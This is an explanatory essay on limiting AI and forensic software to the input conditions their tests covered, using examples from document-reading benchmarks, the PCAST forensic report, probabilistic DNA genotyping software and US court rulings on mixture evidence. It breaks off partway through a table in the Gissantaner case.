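# Restricting AI systems to the input conditions their tests covered

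## What it means to test a system for a range of inputs

Developers measure an AI system's accuracy on a test set, a collection of inputs for which they know the right answers. The result holds for inputs like those in the set. Users then give the system other inputs, such as a blurred photograph when the test used portraits, data from a patient younger than anyone in the trial, or images of a road in snow. The system usually returns an answer anyway, and nobody knows how often that answer is wrong. One response is to restrict a system to the input conditions its tests covered. Such rules exist for eye-disease screening software and self-driving cars. The longest-running argument about them has been in criminal courts, over forensic methods such as comparing fingerprints, bullets and DNA.

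### A scanner and 300 clean pages

Suppose a company sells a program that converts printed forms into text. The company tests it on 300 clean office scans of flat, evenly lit pages, and the program reads every page correctly.

Image resolution, lighting, the flatness of the paper and print quality can all affect how well the program reads. Each is an input condition, meaning a property of an input or its setting that can affect performance. The validated range is the set of input conditions for which test evidence supports a stated level of performance. For this program, that range is flat, evenly lit pages from an office scanner. The definition includes a level of performance because a program may read crumpled pages well enough to sort post but not nearly well enough to copy drug doses.

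The input check is the procedure for deciding whether a given page lies inside that range. A clerk may do it by glancing at each image, or software may do it by measuring blur. The check can go wrong by accepting pages outside the range or rejecting pages inside it.

Now a branch office without a scanner starts sending phone photographs. The program returns text as before, nobody complains, and other branches do the same. This is erosion of scope, the spread of use beyond the validated range without new test evidence. It is hard to notice because it can happen without anyone deciding on it.

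Document readers can score much lower when input conditions change. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduced a benchmark, PureDocBench, whose ten simulated capture scenarios can serve as a list of input conditions. They include a clean flatbed scan, a book scan with a shadow in the gutter, a copy of a copy, and a phone picture in low light. The benchmark also has clean, digitally degraded, and physically recaptured versions of each page. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives the specialised reader MinerU2.5-Pro a score of 75.87 on the clean pages and 62.56 on the recaptured ones. OvisOCR3 lost 7.84 points between the two and its predecessor OvisOCR2 lost 15.04, so a buyer could not estimate performance on recaptured pages by applying one standard reduction to every clean-page score.

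Changing the input conditions can also change how systems rank. *DocPTBench* (2025) tested document-reading models on digital originals and on photographed documents. Some models that did worse on the originals did better than many of the specialised ones on the photographs. On English pages, MonkeyOCR's edit score, on which higher is worse, rose from 14.6 on the originals to 46.4 on the photographs. Specialised models often rely on text sitting in neat rectangles, and text on a curled page doesn't.

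### PCAST and the bounds of a test

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) was a group of leading scientists and engineers whom the US President appointed to advise on policy. In 2015, six years after a highly critical review by the National Research Council, President Obama asked PCAST what more could be done scientifically to ensure the validity of forensic evidence. PCAST responded with *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). When the White House (2016) announced the report's release on 20 September 2016, it pointed to wrongful convictions in which forensic science had played a part.

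PCAST considered only feature-comparison methods, in which an examiner compares a sample from a crime scene with one from a known source, such as a suspect's finger or gun, and judges whether they came from the same source. US federal rules allow expert testimony only if it comes from "reliable principles and methods" and the expert has reliably applied them to the facts of the case. PCAST defined a scientific standard for each of these two requirements.

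Foundational validity is evidence that a method can, in principle, give repeatable, reproducible and accurate results at a known error rate. Results are repeatable if the same examiner gets them again from the same source, and reproducible if different examiners agree on them. Validity as applied is evidence that the practitioner carried out the method reliably in the case at hand. For the scanner, the 300-page test bears on foundational validity. Validity as applied concerns whether the program read a particular form correctly, which depends on how the clerk captured the page and which version of the software was running.

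PCAST held that only a black-box study can establish the foundational validity of a method that relies on human judgement. In such a study, researchers give many examiners problems with known answers and count the errors. For methods with precisely defined steps, PCAST accepted tests of each step. A neural network falls between these two kinds of method because it runs automatically but few of its internal steps have a meaning that anyone could check separately. In practice, testers mostly treat it as a black box too.

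The problems in the study have to resemble the problems in use. PCAST's example was that the chance of a false match between complete, cleanly scanned fingerprints is irrelevant to the distorted, partial prints that police lift from surfaces. The same requirement is part of validity as applied, because PCAST also wanted the expert to show that the samples in the studies were relevant to the facts of the case. Someone therefore has to show that the case falls within the tested range.

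The Justice Department objected on the day of release that PCAST had left out numerous published studies. PCAST invited submissions and reviewed more than 400 papers that 26 respondents had cited. In December, the Department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer. PCAST (2017) reported the results in an addendum approved on 6 January, and wrote that the test problems "define the specific bounds" within which a study has established a method's validity and reliability. It also counted the sample's complexity as part of the method's definition, so analysing one person's DNA and identifying someone who left 1% of a three-person mixture are different methods, even where the laboratory work is the same. PCAST found that studies of complex DNA mixtures had covered only a limited range of samples, and that only one well-designed study had tested firearms comparison.

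Many forensic organisations replied that experience, training and accreditation could also show that a method works. PCAST accepted that these help people carry out a valid method properly, but denied that they can establish its error rate. Its 2016 report cites a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit, who had testified to an error rate of one in 11 million because the bureau knew of one mistake among 11 million identifications. That figure assumes that every mistake had been discovered. The scanner company would make the same error if it concluded that its program can read phone photographs because no one had reported a mistake on them for a year.

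Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, stress that foundational validity belongs to a defined method and not to good results as such. Fingerprint examiners can be very accurate in studies, but they do not all work in the same way, so their scores can't be attributed to any particular procedure. Software has a version of this problem, since an update may change the method without changing the product's name. The paper also treats foundational validity as a continuum, with no point at which the work of establishing it is finished.

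The edge of a validated range seems less sharp than the word "bounds" suggests, because each test covers a single point and a person decides how far the range extends around those points. If a company tested a system for reading scanned pages at 300 and 600 dots per inch, a page at 400 is probably safe and a page at 100 probably is not. Both judgements depend on assumptions about how resolution affects reading, as well as on the test results.

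### Construct, internal and external validity

Researchers who run experiments on people already have terms for the conclusions a test can support. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts these terms from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its users think it measures. If the company counts correctly read characters but its customers care whether the amount due is right, a system that scores 99.9% may still get some amounts wrong.

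A test result is internally valid if it has the cause the tester gives for it. Perhaps the program did well because the 300 test pages used the same template as its training pages. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that randomly splitting one dataset into training and test halves can leave the same flaw in both, so that the program passes without the skill its makers credit it with.

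External validity is the extent to which a test result holds for other people, inputs and settings. A validated range is a claim of external validity within stated limits. The trial guidelines similarly advise every study to state the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation for which its findings should hold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also asks, in its AI Risk Management Framework, that accuracy figures always come with realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

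### How many tests a range needs

No errors in 300 tests does not mean an error rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, who had small drug trials in mind, give the solution:

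upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 pages with no errors, this bound is 1.0%. PCAST wanted juries to hear the bound and not just the test result. An expert whose method made no errors in 100 tests would tell them that the error rate could be as high as 3.0%. With no errors in 10 tests, it could be as high as 26%.

Suppose the company wants to cover a wider range, so it spreads its 300 pages over twelve conditions, with 25 pages in each, and again finds no errors. The bound on the error rate is still about 1% for a mix of pages in those same proportions. But for any single condition the bound is 11.3%, or roughly 1 in 9, because only 25 of the tests count.

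The two figures are compatible. A program that misread 11.3% of pages in one condition and none in the other eleven would have an average error rate just under 1%, and it would read all 300 pages correctly about one time in twenty. The average is of little use to a branch office that sends only low-light photographs.

To bring the bound down to 1% in every condition, the company would need 299 error-free pages in each, or nearly 3,600 altogether. Twelve is a small number of conditions, since three levels of light and four resolutions already make twelve, and a second type of paper makes twenty-four. Testers can run fewer tests by assuming that light and resolution affect errors separately, but they then need evidence for that assumption. The formula also requires the tests to be independent, which 300 images of the same ten forms would not be.

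Much AI testing falls well short of this. Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results (cited in *EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

### What outside inputs and an input check do to the error rate

Suppose the error rate is 1% inside the range and 20% outside it, and one page in ten comes from outside. Of 1,000 pages, the 900 inside give 9 errors and the 100 outside give 20, for a total of 29, or 2.9%. The company's 1% figure is still correct for clean pages, but its customers see nearly three times that rate, and over two thirds of the errors come from the 10% of pages outside the range.

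The 20% is an invented number, and in practice it is the one figure nobody has. The real figure might be 3% or 60%, and it cannot be determined from evidence inside the range. Finding out requires testing outside the range, which is also the first step towards widening it.

An input check changes the sum. Suppose it stops 80% of the outside pages and wrongly refuses 5% of the inside ones.

| Per 1,000 pages | Inside the range | Outside the range | All |
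|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Refused by the check | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Accepted | 855 | 20 | 875 |
| Errors among accepted pages | 8.55 | 4 | 12.55 |

The error rate among accepted pages is 12.55 out of 875, or about 1.4%, which is half the rate without a check. But the check sends back 12.5% of all pages, and more than a third of those were fine.

An error rate depends on which tests are counted. PCAST gave the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Its false-positive rate is 1% over all tests but 100% over the tests that reached a conclusion, which are the ones whose results reach a jury. Similarly, a scanner's customers rely on the pages it accepts, so the error rate on those pages is the one that matters to them.

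Even with a check, the error rate rises as the share of outside pages grows. If that share goes from 10% to 30% and the check works exactly as before, the error rate among accepted pages rises to about 2.6%, and the check refuses 27.5% of all pages. Staff who must type in every refused page by hand would have reason to loosen the check. These figures also assume that the outside pages the check misses are no harder to read than the ones it catches. They may be easier, since they probably look more like clean pages, but that would also need a test.

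### Five questions for any limited system

A rule that ties permitted inputs to test evidence has to settle five things, whatever the system.

- Which conditions define the range? For the scanner they might be resolution, light and flatness. A condition that the testers never recorded cannot serve as a limit.
- Who set it? It could be the developer, the laboratory that uses the system, a regulator or a judge. PCAST wanted people with no stake in the outcome to conduct or oversee validation studies.
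- What checks each input? It may be a person, a program or nothing at all. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a limit which appears only in technical documentation may have little effect on how people use the output.
- What happens outside the range? The system can refuse, warn the user or pass the input to a person. In its voluntary playbook on AI risk, NIST suggests alerting users downstream and logging the input data whenever someone tries to use a system beyond its "range of system validity".
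- What must someone do to widen it? New tests can come before the new use, or the new use can come first and the tests later, if ever. A range can also shrink without anyone touching its written limits: Mukundan and colleagues count a new model, a new patient population and a new workflow among the changes that should trigger fresh validation.

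## Which DNA mixtures the software has been tested on

PCAST set an unusually precise range for software that interprets mixed DNA. Laboratories once needed a visible stain containing thousands of cells to produce a DNA profile. They can now use the few skin cells that someone leaves on a door handle, which tends to carry cells from several people, so mixtures have become common in casework. Mixtures vary in how many people contributed, how much DNA each one left and how far it has decayed, and software that works well on one mixture may do poorly on another.

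### Why a mixture is hard to read

A forensic DNA profile covers about twenty places in the genome, known as loci. At each locus a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Each variant is called an allele and is named after its repeat count. Everyone has two alleles per locus, one from each parent. The laboratory copies the DNA millions of times, sorts the copies by length and plots them as peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly reflects how much of that allele was in the sample.

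One person's DNA gives one or two peaks at a locus. If a two-person mixture has peaks at 12, 13 and 14, six different pairs of genotypes could explain them. For example, one person could be 12,13 and the other 13,14, or one could be 12,12 and the other 13,14. Shared alleles also make it hard to count the contributors, because three people who share many alleles can produce as few peaks as two people who don't.

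The copying process sometimes slips and produces a fragment of the wrong length, usually one repeat too short. This adds an extra peak, an artefact called stutter. The peak at 12 might be a by-product of copying the 13. Stutter peaks are small, but so are the real peaks of someone who left very little DNA, and an analyst may be unable to tell them apart.

Alleles can also go missing when a sample contains only a few cells, because some may by chance not be copied enough to show up. This is called dropout. *Summarized Information from Publicly Accessible Validation Studies* (Butler, 2024) puts the level at which dropout commonly begins at 100 to 125 picograms of DNA, or about 15 to 20 cells' worth. Below that, failing to detect one of a suspect's alleles no longer rules the suspect out.

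### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

Older methods sorted genotypes into possible and impossible, which works badly when alleles may have dropped out. Probabilistic genotyping software gives each possible genotype a weight instead, according to how well it would explain the peaks. It then compares two propositions. Under H1, the suspect and some unknown people contributed to the sample. Under H2, the same number of people contributed, but all of them are unknown and unrelated to the suspect. The result is a likelihood ratio, which says how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed than if they did not:

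LR = Pr(peaks | H1) / Pr(peaks | H2)

In an invented example with a single locus, a sample contains DNA from a victim, whose genotype is 14,15, and from one other person. The sample has tall peaks from the victim and small ones at 12 and 13. The 13 peak could be stutter from the victim's 14. In the population, 10% of alleles are 12s and 20% are 13s.

| Other person's genotype | Explanation of the small peaks | Weight | Share of population |
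|---|---|---|---|
| 12,13 | Both are real | 0.7 | 4% |
| 12,12 | The 13 is stutter | 0.1 | 1% |
| 12 and any other allele | The 13 is stutter, and the other allele dropped out or lies under the victim's peaks | 0.2 | 14% |

If the suspect's genotype is 12,13, the top of the ratio is 0.7. The bottom is the average weight across everyone who might have left the DNA, which is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.14, or 0.057. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 12, which is weak evidence. But the software multiplies the ratios across loci, and twenty loci like this one would give a 22-digit ratio.

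Multiplying the ratios across loci also magnifies the effect of small modelling choices. Suppose a second program treats stutter and dropout as somewhat more likely, and gives the three rows weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The ratio at this locus falls from about 12 to about 5. Over twenty such loci, the two programs' combined ratios would differ by a factor of more than ten million.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the choice of propositions. In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for NIST, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) repeat a textbook example that uses two loci. The ratio was over 4,000 when the analyst assumed that the victim had contributed, and 8 when the alternative source was the suspect's untested brother. They conclude that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, because it always depends on a model and a set of assumptions.

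According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, the software always reports a result, whatever the quality of the sample or the number of contributors. A poor profile generally gives a ratio close to 1, which favours neither side. This safeguard is useful, but it relies on the same model whose accuracy on poor profiles is in question. Some programs also report how well the data fit the model, and an analyst must then decide how to respond.

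### PCAST's range and the four donors

PCAST judged that the published studies supported probabilistic genotyping for samples with three contributors, where the person of interest supplied at least 20% of the DNA. It called this range approximate. It found little testing on samples with more contributors or a smaller share from the person of interest.

Some studies had used four- and five-person mixtures, but PCAST objected that many of these came from only a few sets of people, sometimes just one. Much of the difficulty of interpreting a mixture depends on how much the contributors' alleles overlap, and mixing the same people's DNA in new proportions doesn't change that overlap. If those people happen to share few alleles, the tests will overstate how well the software performs.

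Butler's list of the studies that PCAST reviewed supports this. One STRmix study from 2014 made all its mixtures from four donors, and two later studies reused its data. Four donors can form only one group of four, no matter how many mixtures researchers make from them. A 2015 study of TrueAllele, a rival program, made ten five-person mixtures from five donors, so all ten contained DNA from the same five people. These studies have the same problem as the 300 scans of the same ten forms, and here the software's results may go before a jury.

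PCAST's range also has a gap, because it gives a contributor's share of the DNA but not the amount. A human cell holds about 6.6 picograms of DNA. A 20% share of a 1,000-picogram sample is 200 picograms, which is comfortably above the level where dropout occurs, but 20% of a 100-picogram sample is only about three cells' worth. Three respondents suggested that PCAST refer to complex samples and not just complex mixtures, so as to include small and degraded samples. PCAST agreed that this could be useful, and its advice to judges lists the quantity and quality of the DNA alongside the number of contributors and their shares.

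### The New York case and the two developers

In late August 2016, a few days before PCAST approved its report, a judge in upstate New York excluded probabilistic genotyping evidence from the trial over the murder of Garrett Phillips because the method's validity had not been tested enough. STRmix and TrueAllele had given different results on whether roughly 1% of the DNA in a sample came from the defendant. The defendant was later acquitted.

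One per cent of a 1,000-picogram sample is 10 picograms, about the amount of DNA in one and a half cells. At that level, much of a person's profile may be missing, and the peaks that remain can be the same height as stutter peaks. Nobody knew the true answer in the New York case, so the disagreement does not establish which program was wrong. But courts might have treated the two programs as interchangeable, and their disagreement shows that they were not at 1%.

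PCAST then met the two developers, John Buckleton of STRmix and Mark Perlin of TrueAllele, together with NIST's John Butler, to discuss how to establish the range in which such software is valid. Buckleton agreed that developers needed to test their programs on different kinds of mixture. Perlin argued that testing was unnecessary because the likelihood-ratio approach in TrueAllele made it mathematically impossible to wrongly implicate someone.

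Perlin's position is close to a mathematical result about people who did not contribute to a sample. Their average likelihood ratio, taken over all the peaks that might appear, is at most 1. Each possible set of peaks has probability Pr(peaks | H2) and a likelihood ratio of Pr(peaks | H1) / Pr(peaks | H2). Multiplying the two gives Pr(peaks | H1), and these probabilities add up to at most 1. A ratio of a million or more can therefore occur for at most one non-contributor in a million.

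So even with a perfect model, false inclusion is rare but still possible. More importantly, the argument only works if the model's probabilities match how real peaks behave. In reply, PCAST accepted that likelihood ratios are mathematically sound, but said that applying them requires assumptions about DNA profiles, and that errors in those assumptions can lead to errors in the results. Butler noted that at each locus the programmer has to make assumptions about, for example, how stutter behaves and how often alleles drop out.

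I think it is fair to say that later evidence has favoured PCAST.

Comparing programs can expose coding mistakes that no theorem about likelihood ratios would reveal. Butler and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues compared STRmix with another program, EuroForMix, in 2021 and found a coding mistake in how EuroForMix modelled stutter.

Relatives are another weak point, because H2 normally assumes that the unknown contributors are unrelated to the suspect. The Las Vegas police laboratory tested STRmix on deliberately difficult mixtures that included close relatives. A few non-contributors whose relatives had contributed received likelihood ratios between a thousand and ten trillion. The software may have calculated these ratios correctly, since the profile of a contributor's brother does fit the mixture better than a stranger's. But such a ratio would badly mislead a jury that wasn't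 told about the assumption.

### How the tested range grew

Bright and colleagues published the largest response to PCAST in 2018. Thirty-one laboratories sent STRmix's developer the profiles of mixtures they had made for their own validation work. They also sent their software settings, the contributors' profiles and the number of contributors each mixture appeared to have. Butler reports that this produced 2,825 mixtures from eight DNA kits, of which 1,315 had three people, 1,263 had four, 182 had five and 65 had six.

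The researchers compared the mixtures with DNA from contributors and non-contributors. The ratios for the two groups moved closer together as the amount of DNA per contributor fell. Bright and colleagues concluded that profiles with little DNA are less informative but not unreliable. This is reasonable as a description of the overall trend, but a trend across thousands of mixtures is weak evidence of how far off any one ratio might be.

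The pooled data largely resolve PCAST's complaint about four-person mixtures, because they come from many laboratories rather than one small group of donors. The evidence for five- and six-person mixtures is weaker, since they make up only 9% of the total. The developer also ran the analysis itself. Butler's table lists the amounts of DNA and the mixture proportions as not explicitly stated, so an outsider can't tell how many of the 1,263 four-person mixtures had a contributor who supplied 20%, 5% or 1% of the DNA.

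In 2020, Bauer and colleagues tested TrueAllele on mixtures of two to ten people, with two mixtures for each number of contributors and 500 picograms of DNA in each mixture. In the more uneven ten-person mixture, the two smallest contributors each supplied about 1%, or 5 picograms, which is less than the DNA in one cell. The study covered far more contributors per mixture than PCAST's range, but two mixtures for each number is a very small sample. By the formula for error-free tests, two successes are compatible with an error rate of up to 78%. Comparing each mixture with many people gives more results, but they all depend on the same two mixtures.

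By the end of 2024, Butler had found 72 published studies, compared with the eight that PCAST had reviewed. Forty-four of the 72 included at least one four-person mixture, and 14 included a five-person mixture.

Greenspoon and colleagues (2024) put STRmix and TrueAllele side by side on 48 mixtures of two to four people. Butler and colleagues give the results of the 152 comparisons:

| Difference between the two ratios | Comparisons | Share |
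|---|---|---|
| Up to a factor of 100 | 79 | 52% |
| Between 100 and 10,000 | 33 | 22% |
| 10,000 or more | 40 | 26% |

Most of the large gaps would not have changed anyone's conclusion. Greenspoon and colleagues counted only 14 comparisons, or 9%, where the difference was informative. But on one four-person mixture containing degraded DNA, TrueAllele's ratio favoured exclusion by a factor of more than ten million, while STRmix's favoured inclusion by a factor of more than a million. The researchers traced the gap to how the programs handle missing alleles and stutter, the two assumptions Butler had named to PCAST eight years earlier.

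Agreement is much better when laboratories use the same program. Three laboratories ran STRmix on identical files from 265 profiles, and over 92% of the ratios were within a factor of ten of each other. Another study compared settings from eight laboratories and found that results were essentially identical once a contributor had supplied roughly 100 to 150 picograms of DNA. A limit based on the amount of DNA from each person might therefore work better than one based on percentages. Butler and colleagues point out that the study did not settle whether laboratories should restrict the software to such samples.

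### What NIST could and could not assess

In its review, NIST set out to assess how reliable mixture interpretation is, using public data. It published a draft in 2021, received 63 sets of comments, and dropped the idea of an overall verdict, partly because a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. Tests on known mixtures can show how often a ratio supports the wrong conclusion, but not whether it should have been 40,000 rather than 4 million.

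Researchers can check whether the software's likelihood ratios are right on average, which they call calibration, but the largest ratios are very hard to check. Without a statistical shortcut, checking a ratio of a billion would take more than a billion tests on people who did not contribute to the mixture.

The other obstacle was the data. Butler and colleagues concluded that public validation data lack the detail an outsider would need to judge the reliability of laboratories' practices. Several laboratories offered to show NIST their studies in private. Butler and colleagues declined, because outsiders would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. Some laboratories answered that the profiles belong to donors who never agreed to publication. This is a serious difficulty, although later studies have obtained consent to share their donors' profiles.

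Butler found 20 summaries of laboratories' own validation studies online. STRmix's commercial provider had carried out and written up half of the studies. Many of the summaries did not clearly state how many samples were tested. Seven covered five-person mixtures. Butler counted thousands of tested samples across all the public sources, but warned that they may cover only a small portion of the situations in which laboratories use the software.

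The review still calls probabilistic genotyping the best available tool, provided that validation data from known samples of similar complexity support its use in the case. It also says that nobody should apply a general statement about reliability to a particular case. The review's position is stricter than PCAST's in one respect, because it would require tests on comparable samples even for a sample with three contributors and a 20% share.

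### Who signs off a range

In the United States, several bodies help approve the software, but each laboratory's DNA technical leader makes the decision. The developer first tests the program and usually publishes the results. Each laboratory then tests the method on its own equipment, a step called internal validation, because DNA kits, instruments and settings all affect the peaks. The technical leader reviews the results, declares the method fit for purpose and may set limits on its use.

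The 2020 edition of the FBI's Quality Assurance Standards requires mixture studies to include the range of contributor numbers, DNA amounts and mixture ratios that the laboratory expects to interpret in casework. It also requires written interpretation rules that the internal validation supports. The 2015 guidelines from the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM) also recommend testing how allele sharing among contributors affects the software.

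These rules cover which samples to test in much more detail than how well the software must perform on them, though a validated range needs both. The technical leader decides what performance is good enough, and the standard can differ between laboratories.

An external auditor has to evaluate and approve each validation study once, and answers questions such as whether the laboratory did mixture studies with yes, no or not applicable. Butler and colleagues note that the audit has no mechanism for assessing how reliably the method performed. Accreditation can therefore confirm that a study exists without confirming that its results justify the laboratory's limits.

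Some technical leaders set limits narrower than the range they tested. The Las Vegas laboratory tested STRmix on 15 five-person mixtures but approved it only for mixtures of up to four people. The laboratory also reports any likelihood ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as uninformative.

To apply such a limit in casework, an analyst must estimate the number of contributors from the same ambiguous peaks. Relatives make this harder because their shared alleles can make a mixture look as if it has fewer contributors. In a 2024 proficiency test, laboratories received a four-person mixture with dropout. Their estimates ranged from three to five contributors and their likelihood ratios from about 100 to 10^28, and seven results wrongly excluded a contributor. A laboratory with a four-person limit would have accepted or refused that sample depending on its analyst's estimate.

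## How courts decide whether a DNA sample is inside the tested range

A laboratory's limits on its software affect a trial only if the judge enforces them. In four US federal rulings between 2019 and 2026, two trial judges excluded DNA results because the sample may have had more contributors than the laboratory had tested, while two appeals courts accepted results and left any doubts to cross-examination.

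### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 lets an expert testify if the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reliably applies them to the case. The last two requirements correspond to what PCAST calls foundational validity and validity as applied. The judge decides whether the testimony meets the rule's requirements before the jury hears it.

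In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges some questions for evaluating a scientific method: whether people can test it and have done so, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards exist to keep that rate down, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. None of these questions is directly about whether the tests covered inputs like the one in the case, so a judge can answer them all without considering the validated range.

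The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, and the jury decides its weight, meaning how much to believe it. Many courts had treated Rule 702's requirements as questions of weight. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives this as a reason for the rule's 2023 amendment, which spells out that the party offering the evidence must show that it more likely than not meets the requirements.

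### A door handle with four people's DNA, or five

In *United States v. Williams*, Reginald Elmore was accused of murdering two men who were shot in a rental car in 2008. In 2012, the Serological Research Institute (SERI), a forensic laboratory, reported that a door handle carried DNA from at least five people. Elmore could have been a minor contributor, but so could about four in seven people.

Six years later, the government asked SERI to test the car again. A second analyst, Phillip Hopper, used a newer DNA kit and a program called Bullet, which SERI had validated for mixtures of two to four people. He decided that the DNA on the handle came from four people, and Bullet gave a likelihood ratio of 270,000 for Elmore. Orrick (2019), the trial judge, excluded the result because Hopper had not reliably shown that there were only four.

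Hopper had found seven alleles at each of two loci, which requires at least four contributors. One of those loci also had a faint peak, below the detection threshold, that might have been an eighth allele. If so, the sample could be a four-person mixture only if no two contributors shared an allele there, nobody had two copies of the same allele, and no alleles had dropped out. But Hopper had 35% less DNA than the kit's recommended amount, and the sample had degraded since 2012. The first analyst now said his count of five was probably a mistake, though he couldn't remember how he had reached it.

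SERI's own validation of the new kit was worse for the government, because SERI underestimated the number of contributors in every five-person mixture. Hopper explained that the donors happened to share alleles, so no locus could show more than eight. SERI often used employees and friends as donors, and a small group of donors can distort a test in this direction too. Orrick replied that a 100% error rate gave no confidence that SERI would do better if the same coincidence arose in a real case.

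Hopper also reran Bullet with five contributors and got a ratio of about 60,000, less than a fivefold drop, which still strongly implicated Elmore. Orrick refused to rely on this result because SERI had never validated Bullet for five people. The refusal was strict but correct, since the reassuring ratio came from a use of Bullet whose accuracy was unknown.

### How often analysts undercount

An analyst who underestimates the number of contributors to a DNA sample can wrongly place it inside the tested range. Analysts tend to err in this direction because mixtures with many contributors look like they have fewer.

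An idealised example shows why. Suppose a kit covers twenty loci, each with ten equally common alleles in the population, and every allele in the sample is visible. An analyst who only counts alleles will notice the fifth person if at least one locus shows nine different alleles. The same calculation for other mixtures gives:

| People in the mixture | Different alleles needed at one locus | Chance at any given locus | Chance that no locus shows enough |
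|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 60% | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 7 | 19% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 9 | 1.7% | 71% |
| 6 | 11 | 0% | 100% |

If a locus has only ten possible alleles, a mixture of six people can't show the eleven needed to prove that more than five people contributed. Some real loci have many more alleles, and analysts also use peak heights, both of which help them estimate the number of contributors. Dropout, where some alleles aren't detected, makes this harder.

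Laboratories report similar error rates. Curiel (2024) collected several of them in *United States v. Ortiz*. In data that Bright and colleagues pooled from 31 laboratories, analysts counted the contributors correctly in 98% of three-person mixtures, but undercounted them in 64% of five-person mixtures and all six-person mixtures. In a 2023 study of 134 analysts by Hicklin and colleagues, only 5% identified the five-person mixtures correctly and none gave exactly six for the six-person mixture, although some gave a range that included six. In a 2015 simulation, allele sharing alone made 86% of six-person mixtures look like they came from five or fewer people.

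These figures give the chance that an analyst will undercount a five-person sample, but a judge needs to know the chance that a sample counted as having four contributors really has five. The government made a version of this point in *Williams*, arguing that frequent miscounts in studies did not prove a miscount in the door handle sample.

Suppose a laboratory receives 80 four-person samples and 20 five-person samples. It counts all the four-person samples correctly but miscounts 64% of the five-person samples as four-person. It then accepts about 93 samples as four-person mixtures, and 13 of those (14%) have five contributors. If the two kinds were equally common, 39% of the accepted samples would have five contributors. Nobody knows the true proportions in casework, because laboratories would have to learn them from the same unreliable counts.

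A judge therefore has reason to check the sample itself for signs that it has more contributors than the laboratory counted. Curiel distinguished an earlier case, *United States v. Lewis*, on this ground. The court in *Lewis* had admitted a four-person result from a laboratory with counting error rates of 55% to 65%, but little about that sample suggested an extra contributor.

### A gun, a mother and a daughter

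In *Ortiz*, there were many signs that the sample might be outside the tested range. In January 2020, San Diego police stopped a car with four people in it and found a handgun. The police laboratory decided that the gun carried DNA from five people, and STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 542 million for Francisco Ortiz, one of the passengers. The laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors, and under its manual, six-person samples were unsuitable for comparison. In the laboratory's own tests, an analyst had miscounted the contributors in 45% of the five-person mixtures.

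The defence's expert, Dan Krane, saw twelve peaks at several loci, which would mean at least six people. The laboratory's analyst, Adam Dutra, thought two of the twelve were artefacts. His best estimate was five contributors, but he said he couldn't be certain there weren't six. The sample was also small, at 450 picograms, and each of Dutra's three runs used about 15% of it, which made dropout more likely.

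Even ten peaks could have come from six people. Two of the others in the car were a mother and daughter, who must share at least one allele at every locus. If both had left DNA on the gun, five people including them could supply at most nine different alleles, so ten would require a sixth person.

Nobody had told Dutra about the relationship. Keeping case details from analysts protects them from bias, but here it left him without a fact relevant to the count. A colleague could have told him that relatives might be involved without revealing anything else about the case.

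The government also argued that a wrong count of contributors would not matter, because undercounting makes STRmix err in the defendant's favour. Some evidence supported this. Bright and colleagues found that undercounting could exclude a true contributor, and that the risk of including an innocent person came from overcounting. The FBI had deliberately undercounted three three-person mixtures and saw no effect. But when the San Diego laboratory undercounted five-person mixtures, it got several false inclusions, with likelihood ratios of up to 539.

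The government pointed out that a ratio of 539 is far from 542 million. Curiel still refused to extrapolate, because none of the studies had analysed how a wrong count of contributors affects the results for six-person mixtures. He added that if the count didn't matter, the laboratory could run six-person samples as five-person ones, but its policy was to reject them.

He also excluded the evidence under Rule 403, which lets a judge keep out evidence whose power to mislead substantially outweighs its value. Neither expert had considered the relationship between the mother and daughter, so the jurors would have had to guess its effect. Jurors who decided there were six contributors might still have found it hard to ignore the figure of 542 million.

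### Forty-nine picograms on a pistol

A sample can also fall outside the range because one person left very little DNA. Michigan police found a pistol in a chest that belonged to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. The state police laboratory found DNA from three people on the pistol, and STRmix estimated their shares at 68%, 25% and 7%. The 7% share, about 49 picograms or eight or nine cells, is well below the 20% minimum in PCAST's range. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favor of this DNA being Gissantaner's.

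The trial judge excluded the result, mainly because she believed the laboratory had not validated STRmix at such low levels. Sutton (2021), in *United States v. Gissantaner*, wrote the appeals court's decision reversing her. He listed four of the laboratory's tests with small contributors:

| Sample | Smallest contributor's share | Amount of DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Test mixture | 4% | Not given |
| Another test mixture | Not given | 26 picograms |
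| Laboratory-made mixture in the supplementary data | 3.2% | 32 picograms |
| Sample from an earlier criminal case | 4% | 10 picograms |
| The pistol | 7% | 49 picograms |

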